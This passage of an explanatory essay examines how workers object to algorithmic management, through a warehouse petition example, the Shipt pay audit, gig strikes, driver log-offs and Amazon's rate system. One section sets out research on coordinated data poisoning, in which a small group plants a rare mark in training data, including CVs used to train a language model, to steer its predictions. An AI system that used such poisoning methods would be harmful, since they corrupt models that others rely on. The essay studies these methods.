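Fear of retaliation makes the count too low. Suppose it deters half of the pickers who would otherwise have signed, whether or not the rate is safe. Each picker's chance of signing then falls from 0.7 to 0.35 if the rate is unsafe, and from 0.5 to 0.25 if it is safe, so an unsafe rate would produce about 21 signatures. A manager that still used the original figures, and treated the pickers as independent, would see 21 signatures and put the chance of danger below one in a million. With the correct figures, the same 21 signatures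 raise the chance of danger from 20% to about 52%. When workers are afraid to sign, the manager should therefore read very little into the missing names.

Pressure to sign inflates the count. If an organiser stands at the exit with a clipboard while everyone's friends look on, perhaps 95% of workers would sign against an unsafe rate and 90% against a merely unpleasant one. Each signature would then multiply the odds that the rate is unsafe by only 1.06. Supervisors can also apply pressure, for instance by collecting names for a counter-petition in favour of the new rate, and those names should be discounted in the same way.

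A forged signature is no evidence about whether the rate is safe, because it is equally likely to appear either way. Forgery has become harder to spot because a language model can write 40 complaints in 40 different styles, so varied wording no longer suggests that 40 people wrote them. The company will need a way to verify signatures, ideally without revealing the signers to the manager that schedules their work.

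Strategic protest may be the most difficult problem. If the pickers learn that the manager withdraws any rate that a third of them call unsafe, they have a reason to call every increase unsafe. As they become nearly as likely to sign against a merely unwelcome rate as against a dangerous one, the manager can learn almost nothing about danger from the signatures. Employers can be strategic too, for example by announcing a rate of 115 in the hope of settling at 108.

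Workers can object strategically and in good faith. Drivers who log off an app together to push up fares are bargaining, and they can say so openly. An objection becomes deceptive when workers report a danger they don't believe exists. A company partly controls how often this happens, because if it listens only to complaints about safety, workers who are unhappy about pay or consultation will learn to complain about safety.

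Hirschman later took the wave of protest after the US invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings in 1970 as a sign that taking part in a protest can be rewarding in itself and not just a burden. Objecting usually takes some effort or risk, which makes an objection more credible, since fewer people will bother over something trivial. If signing is enjoyable or brings the approval of friends, people are more likely to sign over something trivial. The complaint may still be right, but this is another reason to ask about the trolleys.

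### Objecting to the order or to the machine

Some of the 41 may object less to the rate itself than to the fact that software set it, and restoring the rate of 100 wouldn't resolve that complaint.

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *Toward human-centered AI management*, surveyed 488 people in the UK and found that 66% disapproved of replacing human managers with AI managers, about twice the share that disapproved of AI assistants or co-workers. Acceptance was only weakly related to whether respondents thought an AI manager would be competent, and more strongly related to whether they expected to lose autonomy or have no way to appeal.

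Their online field experiment suggested that people react differently in practice. They hired 504 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to complete a 100-question personality test. They told each worker that either a researcher or an algorithm would judge whether the worker had taken the test seriously, with a $1.30 bonus at stake. The next day, 363 of the workers returned for the verdict, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong for about half of them.

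About 64% of workers took the test seriously under either kind of manager. Motivation and willingness to do similar work again also did not differ significantly. Workers who took the test seriously and wrongly lost the bonus thought this unfair, but no more so when an algorithm had made the mistake.

The survey and the experiment involved different people, so they don't show that anyone's opinion changed. The task also took about 15 minutes, and the algorithm was a simple script that applied the same criteria as the researcher. These conditions are very different from a year of warehouse shifts. Still, the experiment is some evidence that disliking AI managers in the abstract doesn't automatically lead to worse work or a stronger sense of injustice, and that people object to bad decisions whoever makes them.

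Results from other experiments are mixed on how far this generalises. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks* (Abel, Dawi and colleagues, 2026), 1,491 volunteers wrote fundraising messages for a charity that fights hunger, after learning that either people or an AI would assess them. Volunteers less committed to the cause spent 12–14% less time writing when they expected the AI to assess them, while committed volunteers put in the same effort either way. The main reason seemed to be doubt that an AI could recognise a good message. Telling volunteers that the AI would use human-like criteria didn't help.

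On the other hand, Qin, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Perceived Fairness of Human Managers Compared with Artificial Intelligence*, found in a field experiment that employees considered AI evaluations fairer and more accurate than those of the average human manager. The evaluations were structured and based on plenty of data. These results may be consistent if people mainly object to AI judging things that seem subjective. Although items per hour can be counted objectively, deciding how many are reasonable is partly subjective.

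Working under an AI manager can make people feel lower in status, even when it does the job well. Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic management diminishes status*, ran five preregistered studies. In the last, participants invented names for a coffee shop and received feedback and scores from the same GPT-3 system, but some believed a person was managing them. Participants who knew it was an algorithm rated their status in the company's eyes at 3.17 out of 7, compared with 3.63 for the others. They also felt the company treated them with less dignity and respect. In other studies, people assumed that a job with an algorithmic manager must be simple, which helps explain the lower status.

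GPT-3 is very old by the standards of late 2026, but better models wouldn't necessarily remove this effect, because both groups received feedback of the same quality and only the label differed. The effect might weaken as people come to believe that AI can manage complex work. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), also reports that people find the same supportive message less empathetic when they think an AI wrote it. A thoughtful reply to the 41 pickers might therefore be better received if the site manager sent it, provided the site manager had actually considered the matter.

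In the warehouse, the timing helps separate the two complaints. The AI manager was already in charge when the rate was 100, and the petition came two days after the rate rose to 115, so having an AI manager doesn't by itself explain the petition. Resentment of the AI might still make some pickers readier to sign, which would be a reason to give the number of signatures a little less weight, but not to dismiss the objection as prejudice against AI. The pickers can ask for both the old rate and a human to hear appeals, and the company could grant either without the other.

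Workers may sometimes protest too little against an AI manager. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, had 382 people make iron pickaxes in the video game Minecraft for wages that depended on a manager's rating. Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round. An AI manager that followed fixed rules paid 18 cents, yet its workers rated their treatment as no less fair and stayed just as motivated. The researchers suggest that people react less emotionally to a bad rating from a machine because the machine seems impartial and they don't take the rating as disrespect.

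This had a limit, because workers whose AI manager paid only 11 cents did find it less fair and lost some motivation. The sessions lasted about 40 minutes, and the workers couldn't communicate with one another, so they couldn't compare wages or protest together. But if the result holds in real jobs, an AI manager could impose considerably worse terms than a human could before anyone complained. A company that waited for a petition before checking its pay rates might discover a harmful rate too late.

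## What happened when gig workers protested against an algorithm?

In 2020, workers for Shipt, a US grocery-delivery app owned by the retailer Target, compared their wages on a fairly large scale, which the workers in the Minecraft experiment couldn't do. The Shipt workers' campaign is one of the best-documented protests against an algorithm, partly because they collected the evidence themselves.

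### Shipt's new pay formula

Shipt used to pay its workers $5 per order plus 7.5% of the value of the groceries, so anyone could check the pay for an order. In spring 2020 the company began testing a new algorithm, called V2, which based pay on factors including order size, driving distance and shopping time. Shipt said this would be fairer because pay would match effort, but it didn't publish the formula. According to a Human Rights Watch (2020) letter to the company, workers saw an estimated pay range for each order, and Shipt guaranteed only the lower end. Some workers complained that their earnings had fallen by as much as 30%.

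Shipt workers demanded to know how the algorithm set their pay. Marketplace's *Shipt gig workers boycott new pay algorithm* covered a one-day boycott of the app, and a group of workers went on strike in Birmingham, Alabama, on 15 October 2020. Meanwhile, organisers were trying to find out whether pay had fallen. In *Bargaining with the Black-Box*, Calacci and Pentland (2022) describe the audit they carried out with the organisers.

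At first, workers sent in screenshots of their pay history and the organisers typed the numbers into a spreadsheet. The researchers then built a chatbot that received the screenshots by text message and read them automatically. Because the old formula was public, they could calculate what each order would have paid before the change. One September order, for $187.55 of groceries, paid $14.00, compared with $19.07 under the old formula.

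After discarding unreliable readings and workers with fewer than ten orders, the researchers had 5,271 orders from 140 people. V2 paid these workers an average of 57 cents more per order than the old formula would have. But 41% of them were worse off, and half of those lost at least 10%. Those who were worse off tended to lose money every week.

Shipt could therefore truthfully say that average pay had risen, even though pay had fallen for many of the protesters. An AI manager that monitored only the average would have concluded that the complaints were mistaken.

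The 41% figure probably doesn't apply to Shipt's whole workforce of about 200,000. The organisers recruited people through worker forums, and those who suspected a pay cut had more reason to take part. Even a random sample of 140 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The finding that V2 cut some people's pay is much firmer, because it depends only on their own orders and a published formula. Calacci and Pentland also estimate that 35% of shifts paid less than the state minimum wage before tips, but they had to count all the time between a worker's first and last delivery of the day as work, including any breaks.

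Shipt continued with the new algorithm. Some workers had been on V2 since February, and the change was almost complete by mid-October, though others were still on the old formula. Calacci and Pentland record no concession. Pausing the change would probably have been technically easy, since Shipt had been running both formulas for months. The company did respond to a different complaint, which was easier to concede because it was about software misapplying a rule rather than the rule itself. Workers had reported in April that they weren't receiving tips that customers had confirmed paying, and in August, according to Human Rights Watch, Shipt acknowledged the errors.

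An audit like this can also go out of date quickly. Coworker.org, a non-profit that worked with the organisers, reported in *Data Shows Shipt’s “Black-Box” Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers* that the average payout under V2 had fallen about 15% since Shipt moved everyone to it. In the week before 7 October, 60% of the shoppers earned less than they would have under the old formula. The fall might reflect smaller orders rather than a change to the algorithm, and workers can't easily tell which without seeing the formula.

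Other groups have tried to get the data from the companies. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit, helps gig workers use data-protection law to request their records. It took part in a 2021 case in which a court ordered Uber and Ola to share data and explain some automated decisions. In one dispute, Worker Info Exchange challenged a driver's deactivation by comparing the driver's location records with activity on the driver's phone. But company records contain only what the company chose to collect. Workers who gather their own data avoid this problem, but they need somebody who can analyse it. When Calacci and Pentland published their study, no group of workers had yet used the Shipt tool without researchers' help.

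### Ten-minute delivery in India

Blinkit, Zepto and Swiggy Instamart, which deliver groceries in Indian cities, used to promise delivery in ten minutes. Couriers objected to the pressure and the unsafe conditions, and some went on strike in December 2025. Hindustan Times' *Why govt asked Blinkit, Zepto, other quick-commerce platforms to step back* (2026) reports that unrest grew for months before the national government intervened, and that in January 2026 the companies assured the government they would drop the standard ten-minute promise.

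This is the clearest concession among the cases here, but the couriers got it through the government, so it isn't an example of a company deferring to its workers. It is also unclear how much the concession changed, because an app can stop advertising ten-minute delivery to customers and still assign orders, rate couriers and pay bonuses in ways that reward the same speed.

There are weak signs that deliveries stayed fast after the ten-minute promise ended. In August 2026, the Hindi newspaper Punjab Kesari still ran a headline about how these companies manage to deliver in ten minutes. In the same month, Deccan Chronicle's *Telangana Government Holds Emergency Meet Ahead of Gig Workers' Strike* (2026) mentioned that a union president had called for all platforms to remove the ten-minute option and restore the previous pay structure, though this may have been an older demand. Delivery times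 and accident rates from before and after January would be better evidence than either article.

The union, the Telangana Gig and Platform Workers Union, was involved in a wider dispute in its southern Indian state. Andhrajyothy's *నేడు గిగ్‌ వర్కర్ల సమ్మె* (2026) announced a strike for 22 July, from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. The union and a drivers' forum then called an indefinite strike from 8 August. The day before it was due to begin, the state's labour department summoned Uber, Ola, Swiggy, Zomato, Blinkit, Zepto and other companies to a conciliation meeting, and told them to send representatives with authority and bring the relevant records.

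The unions wanted fair minimum fares, enforcement of the official guidelines for ride-hailing companies, and formal adoption of the state's new rules for gig workers. *Telangana Gig Workers Postpone Strike for 10 Days After Govt Assurance* (2026) reports that they put off the strike after the labour minister promised to coordinate the departments involved and take the issues to the state's chief minister. Postponing a strike may be sensible if it gets the right people to meet, but the minister's promises didn't suspend the disputed fares, so the workers bore the cost of waiting.

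Hundreds of drivers and couriers in Mexico City and five Mexican states stopped work for two hours on 15 May 2026. According to Labor Notes' *Mexico's Gig Workers Fight Efforts to Hollow Out Their Employee Status Win* (2026), they wanted fair rates, an end to unjustified deactivations and a collective agreement with Uber, Didi and Rappi. They had already won recognition as employees and were fighting attempts to weaken it. That legal status doesn't settle how an app sets its rates or closes accounts, which may be why they also wanted an agreement with the companies.

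### Logging off together

Drivers can also act on the software directly. In 2019, ABC News reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, were switching off their apps together several times a night. *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (Yu, Ma and Wierman, 2022) quotes the report and explains why the tactic works.

Surge pricing raises fares when there are too few drivers for the number of passengers. When the drivers all go offline, the app registers a shortage, although they are still nearby in their cars. It raises the fare gradually, because platforms usually limit how fast prices can change. After a minute or two, the drivers switch their apps back on and accept trips at the higher fare. The shortage then disappears and the fare falls, and the drivers can go offline again to raise it.

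In *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020) looked for this pattern in about 28 million Uber price estimates, which they collected in mid-2019 for 137 routes in 59 urban areas. At Reagan, fares jumped repeatedly in the late evening, with no apparent connection to the passenger capacity of arriving planes. Prices behaved similarly in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai. The researchers consider coordinated log-offs a likely explanation in those cities too, but they inferred this from prices because they couldn't see which drivers were online.

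It isn't obvious that drivers can keep this up, because any of them could stay online and take a passenger while the others wait. Schröder and colleagues analyse the problem as a game between two drivers. Suppose the normal fare is $10 and a complete shortage adds $5. The table gives one driver's expected earnings under their formula when there are, on average, between one and two passengers for the two drivers.

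| Average number of passengers | Both stay on | You stay on, the other goes off | You go off, the other stays on | Both go off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $6.00 | $10.83 | $2.17 | $9.00 |
| 1.6 | $8.00 | $11.88 | $7.13 | $12.00 |
| 1.8 | $9.00 | $12.22 | $9.78 | $13.50 |

With 1.2 passengers, each driver earns more by staying logged on, regardless of what the other does, so the log-off fails even though both would gain from it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With 1.6 passengers, each earns more by doing the same as the other, so a log-off will work if they trust each other. With 1.8, logging off is better regardless of what the other does. Coordination is therefore easiest when demand is high, and it gets harder if passengers give up when fares rise. An airport late in the evening seems a good place to coordinate, since the drivers wait close together and many travellers have few other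 ways to get home.

A successful log-off can still leave drivers as a group worse off. Yu and colleagues model a larger market in which drivers and passengers keep arriving, and they prove that going offline and returning together can be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no driver gains by acting differently on their own. But if the market is dense enough, the resulting price cycles reduce drivers' total earnings after waiting costs, compared with the steady price that would be best for drivers and passengers together. Some drivers catch the peak price, but many others get trips as it falls, and everyone spends more time waiting. The comparison assumes that the platform aims for this steady price, an assumption that drivers who think the platform is underpaying them might reject.

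Schröder and colleagues report that the platform responded at Reagan by limiting the maximum surge fee. They doubt that this works and think it could backfire where passengers are very sensitive to price, presumably because a lower peak fare keeps more passengers available for the drivers who wait. In the simple game above, where passengers don't react to price, a lower limit does help the platform. Cutting the maximum surge from $5 to $2 would turn the case with 1.6 passengers into a prisoner's dilemma, in which a driver earns $10.75 by staying on while the other is off, and each earns $9.60 if both go off. So the effect of a limit probably depends on the local market.

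Yu and colleagues recommend a price floor. Drivers go offline when the fare drops too low to be worth accepting, so a guaranteed minimum removes much of the reason to do it. The unions in Telangana were asking for something close to this. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026), which reviews this research, also mentions bonuses as a remedy. It points out that the theoretical studies assume drivers know the pricing rule and respond to it with perfect rationality, which real drivers probably don't.

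One weakness of the log-off as a protest is that nobody at the company receives a complaint. The software treats it as a shortage of drivers and raises the fare for a few minutes, but the ordinary fare stays the same. When the company does find out, it may see the log-off as a trick to block rather than a grievance about pay.

### Refusing low offers

DoorDash, a US food-delivery app, offers each order to one courier at a time, and couriers can decline. Two couriers noticed that the app seemed to raise the pay for an order, often by about 25 cents, each time somebody declined it. In 2019 they started #DeclineNow, a campaign that asked couriers to turn down any order paying less than $7. Working Washington, a workers' group in Seattle, organised a similar action on the delivery app Postmates, where couriers refused jobs that didn't carry a bonus.

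Suppose an order starts at $4 and each refusal raises the pay by 25 cents. It takes 12 refusals to reach $7, and a single courier outside the campaign can stop the increases by accepting. If the app offers the order to a random free courier each time, and half of the free couriers are in the campaign, the chance of 12 refusals in a row is 0.5¹², or about 1 in 4,000. If 90% are in the campaign, the chance is 0.9¹², or about 28%.

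| Share of free couriers in the campaign | Chance that a $4 order reaches $7 | Average pay when somebody accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% | $4.25 |
| 80% | 7% | $4.93 |
| 90% | 28% | $5.61 |

So the campaign raises pay on average even when it is small, but most of the increase goes to people who haven't joined. They take orders that participants have made slightly more valuable by declining them, while the participants keep waiting. This "let Harry do it" problem is less severe when couriers are scarce. If the only free courier nearby declines, the app can't send the order to anyone else and must raise its offer.

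In effect, the app gives way to couriers on one order at a time, without anyone at the company deciding that it should. Declining an order doesn't change the starting pay for the next one, and the company can penalise couriers for declining, as Yu and colleagues note ride-hailing platforms often do with drivers.

### How few people can move a learning system

In both surge pricing and #DeclineNow, the software responds to workers by a fairly simple rule. Workers have another kind of leverage over a system that learns from data about them. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) shows how large a group must be to use this leverage.

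In the model, a company trains a classifier, a program that sorts people or items into categories, on data from a whole population. A fraction α (alpha) of that population agrees to change its data in a coordinated way. For example, freelancers might all put the same unusual formatting mark in their CVs and get those CVs labelled "software developer" in the training data. The group's success is measured by how often the trained classifier then gives that label to CVs with the mark.

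The main result is that the necessary share can be tiny if the mark is rare. Let ξ (xi) be the share of ordinary CVs that would contain the mark anyway, and *S* the success rate that the group wants. Against a classifier that learns perfectly from its data, this share is always enough:

α = ξ / (ξ + 1 − *S*)

If one ordinary CV in 10,000 contains the mark and the group wants 90% success, it must make up about 0.1% of the population (α = 0.0001/0.1001). If one in 100 contains it, the group needs about 9%. A rarer mark requires a smaller group because the classifier has little other information about CVs with that mark, so it relies on what the group has supplied. The classifier doesn't have to be perfect, but the group's success declines as the classifier gets worse. Hardt and colleagues corrected this part of their analysis in 2024, but the correction doesn't affect the formula above.

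The researchers tested the idea on nearly 30,000 CVs from a freelancing platform, training a language model more than 2,000 times to predict which of ten IT skills each person had. The mark was a small, unusual dash inserted every 20 words. When the group could change both the text and the label, it reliably controlled the predictions by altering fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training CVs, or under 0.5%.

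But workers often can't change how a platform labels them. When the group could change only the text, it had to mark about 10% of the CVs that already had the desired label, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset, depending on the skill. Even then, it could get the skill onto the list of predictions but couldn't consistently make it the top prediction.

These results depend on assumptions that may not hold on a working platform. The company has to train on the data without filtering out the odd dashes, and the members have to know what to change and all do it. A planted mark also has to be able to achieve their goal. It can get a CV into a better category, but it may not be able to raise their rate of pay.

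The result doesn't mean that 0.5% of the pickers in the warehouse example could bring down their target. If an AI manager sets next month's rate from this month's average, there is no rare mark to exploit, and each picker's influence is proportional to their share of the workforce. If 10% of the pickers worked 20% more slowly, the average would fall by 2%, from 100 items an hour to 98. Shipt's old formula didn't learn from anyone's data, so workers couldn't have changed it by coordinating theirs.

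Later research has mostly complicated the picture. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) found that a group's success rate could fall from nearly 100% to about 25% when a second group was trying to influence the same system. This matters for gig workers, who are often split between several unions, forums and chat groups. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) shows how a group can estimate its chances when it knows only part of what the others are doing. *Sync or Sink* (2025) deals with members who don't follow the plan exactly.

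Recruiting members may be harder than working out how to influence the model. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) notes that free-riding is a problem here, as in other collective action. According to Hardt and colleagues, if joining costs *c* and outsiders enjoy a fraction γ (gamma) of members' benefit, joining is worthwhile only once that benefit exceeds *c*/(1 − γ). With a cost of $2 a week and outsiders receiving 60% of the benefit, members must be getting more than $5 a week before anyone has a selfish reason to join. Past that point the group can sustain itself, but someone has to get it there first. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), which covers a similar strategy for influencing music recommendations through playlists, leaves the app that would coordinate participants to future work.

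Another difference from the protests in India and at Shipt is that a hidden mark works best if the company never notices it, which makes it more like the warehouse workers' tricks than a collective objection. The company learns nothing about what was wrong if the mark succeeds, and can remove the mark in the next update if it finds it.

### What the cases support

None of these reports describes a company suspending a disputed rule while someone investigated the complaint. Shipt kept its rule, the Indian companies dropped a promise at the government's request, and the platform at Reagan changed its pricing to stop the log-offs. But these cases are few and aren't a random sample. Journalists and researchers write about protests that are large, dramatic or easy to document, and much of the evidence comes from groups that support the workers, such as Coworker.org and Labor Notes.

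News coverage could bias the record of these protests in either direction. Small protests that a company ignored rarely make the news, which would make protest look more effective than it is. But a company that quietly restores the old pay rate after a dozen messages from couriers doesn't make the news either, and pausing or deferring may have worked best in those cases. Measuring how often companies give way would require the platforms' internal records of complaints, including those that never became public.

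It is also hard to tell what caused a concession. In India, the strikes, the press coverage and the government's request all came within a few weeks. The government might have acted on road safety without the strikes, or the companies might have dropped the promise anyway because it had become bad publicity. Most plausibly, the unrest gave the government a reason to intervene, and the companies listened because the government could regulate them. If so, the case is evidence that protest can work when an outside authority is willing to take it up, but much weaker evidence about what couriers can achieve alone.

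How long a concession lasts probably depends on whether workers can check it. Anyone can see whether an app still advertises ten-minute delivery, so the companies would find it hard to bring the promise back unnoticed. A change in how the software rewards fast couriers would be much harder to see. At Shipt, any worker with a calculator could check the old pay formula, but nobody outside the company could check V2. If Shipt had agreed to raise pay under V2 by 5% to settle the dispute, the workers would have needed to collect several thousand more screenshots to find out whether it had kept the agreement.

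## What happened when warehouse workers objected to their targets?

Unlike Shipt's workers, who couldn't see the formula that set their pay, warehouse workers usually know their target, and some can watch their progress on a screen all day. But they rarely have good evidence about whether the target is safe. Their employer owns the scan data and much of the injury research.

Amazon is the best-documented case, largely because of *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's health and labour committee (HELP), which Senator Bernie Sanders chaired. The staff collected accounts from nearly 500 workers, held 135 interviews, and obtained 285 documents from Amazon, including parts of its internal studies. The workers chose to take part, and the report argues a case against the company. In its rebuttal, Amazon calls the report selective and outdated,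 and says that 135 people are about 0.018% of its frontline US workforce. The small sample is a fair objection to using the interviews to estimate how common a problem is, but it doesn't affect Amazon's own documents, which are the most useful part of the report.

### How a rate system works

The software calculates each worker's rate from the scans. It also measures the average time between scans (Amazon calls this "takt time") and how long the scanner was idle.

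Pickers in warehouses where robots bring the shelves to them told the committee that they had to pick up to 450 items an hour. Workers who feed small packages into a heat-sealing machine had a target of 600 an hour, or one every six seconds. That is 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks. Another worker had to average 13 seconds or less between scans, including trips to the toilet and time lost to machine faults. If he stopped for ten minutes, he would have to average about 11 seconds for the next hour to get back on target.

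Amazon told the committee that it starts counting "unknown idle time" once a worker has been inactive for a total of 30 minutes without a valid reason, and that more than an hour of it becomes "time off task". Its earlier policy counted gaps of five minutes, which may explain the shorter limits that Cheon and Erickson's interviewees described. In December 2023, a worker in a warehouse of about a million square feet had 48 minutes of idle time and said he had needed the toilet several times. His manager excused 14 minutes for walking there and back and gave him a written warning for the other 34.

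Amazon says that it bases its expectations on what the team at each site achieves in a given week, adjusted for factors such as the season, and that it therefore asks only for what most of the team has shown to be possible. Each week the disciplinary system compares people who do the same job at the same site, and the slowest 5% may receive a warning. Repeated warnings lead to dismissal, although Amazon told the committee that this is rare. New workers are exempt for their first 160 hours. In 2020 the system flagged only people who were also working at half the expected rate or less, but the committee couldn't establish whether this condition still applies.

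Under the condition, nobody would get a warning in a warehouse where everyone works at a similar speed. Without it, the slowest 5% would get warnings however fast the group was. In the example with 60 pickers, that means three people, even if all 60 sped up from 100 items an hour to 115. Each of the three could avoid a warning only by overtaking a colleague.

But if all 60 slowed down together, a standard based on the team's performance should fall with them, while a picker who slowed down alone would risk a warning. Drivers who log off an app together face the same problem. A spreadsheet the committee obtained compares each site with goals from Amazon's corporate systems, so lowering the standard may take more than a slowdown by the local team.

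Low-level human managers told the committee that they had to approach the slowest workers every shift and find out why they were behind. One said that her own managers judged her by the results. A worker who objects that a rate is too high may therefore be raising it first with someone who will look bad if the rate is lowered.

### Injury rates and what to compare them with

In 2023, Amazon's US warehouses recorded 6.54 injuries per 100 workers, compared with 4.8 for all US warehouses. The Senate HELP Committee calculated that Amazon's rate was nearly double the average for other companies' warehouses in every year from 2017 to 2023.

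Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses that have over 1,000 employees, where the average was 5.4 injuries per 100 workers. It says this is fair because the buildings it includes average 1,400 employees. But Amazon employs nearly 80% of the people who work in US warehouses of that size, so the average mostly reflects its own injury rate. If a company with 80% of the workers had 6 injuries per 100 and everybody else had 3, the average would be 5.4. The company would look only 11% worse than average despite having twice its competitors' injury rate.

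Amazon also says that its recordable injury rate fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023, while deliveries got faster, and that injuries that kept people off work for at least a day fell by 75%. The committee's figures show a similar fall in recordable injuries, but also its timing.

| Year | Amazon: injuries per 100 workers | Average for warehouses with over 1,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
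| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

Nearly all of the improvement came in 2020, when, for about seven months, Amazon stopped disciplining people for slowness. The rate then rose and didn't return to its earlier level until 2023. The pandemic changed many other things in 2020, so this is only suggestive. The faster deliveries are weak evidence either way, because Amazon itself says they come from keeping products closer to customers, not from pushing people harder.

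### What Amazon's own studies found

Injuries at Amazon fell in the first months of the pandemic, at one point to 40% below their 2019 level. In 2020 the company started an internal study, Project Soteria, to find out why. The study used over 4 million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks to test 42 possible factors. Injuries rose with the number of items people processed per hour, the total weight they lifted, and customer demand. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for working too slowly. Every 15 extra hours of flexible time off was associated with a 15% lower chance of reporting an injury.

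The Soteria team asked to keep the pause on speed-related discipline while it studied the link further. Amazon's leaders refused and asked for ideas that would reduce injuries without reducing productivity. When discipline resumed in October 2020, Amazon applied it to the slowest 3% of workers instead of the slowest 5%, but later went back to 5%.

Soteria's correlations don't prove that warnings cause injuries. A worker whose back already hurts may slow down, get a warning for it, and only then report the injury. The pandemic also changed who came to work, how crowded the buildings were, and perhaps how willing people were to visit the first-aid room.

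A later, more direct trial ran at a warehouse in Washington State from April to June 2021. Pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift on a different job, and their musculoskeletal disorders (injuries to muscles, joints and tendons) fell by half. They picked more slowly at first, 260 items an hour instead of 300, but by the end they were faster than when they started. The trial covered only one site for three months, and the other job may simply have been easier. Still, the results suggest that the trade-off between safety and output isn't fixed. The committee found no evidence that Amazon made the programme permanent, although the company has said it uses some form of job rotation.

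The Soteria team also proposed a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before a robot brought each new set of shelves. In 2022, Amazon had another internal team, Core AI, check the analysis behind this proposal. Core AI found that faster workers were less likely to be injured. Those who averaged 250 items an hour were injured at little more than half the rate of those who averaged 100. Core AI suggested that some workers were both slower and frailer, and recommended against the trial, which Amazon then dropped.

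Both teams could be right about their data. Strong and healthy people probably work faster and get hurt less, so comparing fast workers with slow ones makes speed look safe. But a company that sets targets needs to know what happens to the same person when the target goes up. Core AI acknowledged that it couldn't tell, because it had no data on the expected rates and couldn't follow individuals over time. A person who had slowed down because of an earlier injury would appear in its data only as a slow worker. An AI manager trained on scan data and injury logs could easily make the same mistake and conclude that pickers would be safer if they worked faster.

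Around 2021, a further study, Project Elderwand, tried to work out how many picks a person's back could take. It put the upper limit at 1,940 in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour. Pickers were averaging 2,398, and over 3,000 at some sites. The team estimated that keeping to the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%. They may have assumed that risk falls in proportion to picks, since 1,940 is also 19.1% below 2,398. They also estimated that every additional 100 picks raise the risk by 0.7% to 0.9%. If those are relative increases, keeping to the limit would reduce the risk by only about 3% to 4%.

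Elderwand proposed software that would stop assigning work to people who were on course to exceed the limit and tell them to take a break. Amazon ran a small preliminary trial and didn't adopt the software. Amazon now says the trial showed that forced breaks were ineffective. According to the committee, though, the trial was designed to measure disruption to operations and was too small to show whether injuries fell.

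Amazon has a stronger point about Washington State, whose labour department had accused it of knowingly exposing workers to hazards. After six weeks of testimony, a judge dismissed the citations and found that the department hadn't proved the pace of work was hazardous. Amazon says the ruling survived an appeal. The ruling doesn't show that the pace was safe, but the judge heard experts from both sides at length, and the evidence included the Soteria documents. Pace probably contributes to injuries in some jobs, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

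### The protests at Shakopee

One of the best-known collective objections to these rates was at Amazon's warehouse in Shakopee, Minnesota, near Minneapolis. Many of the workers were Muslims from Somalia and elsewhere in East Africa, and in 2018 they began organising with the Awood Center, a local workers' group. They wanted a slower pace, especially while fasting during Ramadan, and enough time to pray without falling behind on their rates. One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees described the same problem with ordinary breaks at another site, where workers had to work faster later in the day to make up the 15 minutes.

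Amazon's managers met the workers that autumn, which was unusual for the company in the United States. According to news reports at the time, they offered not to fire anyone over productivity unless two managers agreed, one of them a Somali speaker. They also offered to have a manager answer complaints within five days and to hold quarterly meetings, but they didn't offer a lower rate. The workers considered this inadequate and protested outside the warehouse in December 2018. Some stowers walked out for a few hours the following March, and in July 2019 workers went on strike during Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale, again over the pace of work.

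So the objection reached people with authority, and they were willing to change how the company handled individual cases. A second manager's signature could save a worker's job. But the rate stayed in force, so a worker who was struggling with it in 2018 got a better hearing but still had to work just as fast. Shipt responded to its workers in a similar way, correcting missing tips but keeping the pay formula.

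### Quota laws

The workers' complaints eventually reached state legislatures. California passed the first warehouse quota law in 2021, and New York and Minnesota followed. By December 2024, the Senate HELP Committee counted four states that required warehouse employers to disclose their quotas and the penalties for missing them.

California's law requires large warehouse employers to give workers a written description of each quota. Workers who think a quota has stopped them from taking a break or working safely can also ask for their own speed data. An employer can't enforce a quota that prevents workers from taking their meal and rest breaks, using the toilet or following safety law. If an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of a request or complaint, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. Minnesota's version adds prayer to the protected breaks, which looks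 like a direct response to Shakopee. It also requires the state to investigate a warehouse whose injury rate is at least 30% above the industry average. Amazon's national rate in 2023 was above that threshold.

None of these laws sets a maximum speed. If the 60 pickers worked in California, the company would have to tell them in writing that the rate had gone up to 115, and the 41 who signed the statement would have some protection against reprisals. But to get rid of the new rate, they would have to show that it stopped people from taking breaks or working safely. A rate that only left everybody exhausted by the end of the shift might be lawful. Workers may also have a right to stop dangerous work, but they would again have to show that there was a danger.

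Enforcement has already led to a dispute about what counts as a quota. In June 2024, California fined Amazon nearly $6 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon replied that it has no "fixed quotas" and evaluates people against their colleagues. The Senate committee considers this evasive wording, since its staff saw a whiteboard with expected rates when they visited a warehouse. Amazon may be literally right that a number which changes with the team's performance isn't fixed. But workers who can lose their jobs for missing a number have good reason to want to know what it is, and a changing number is harder to plan around.

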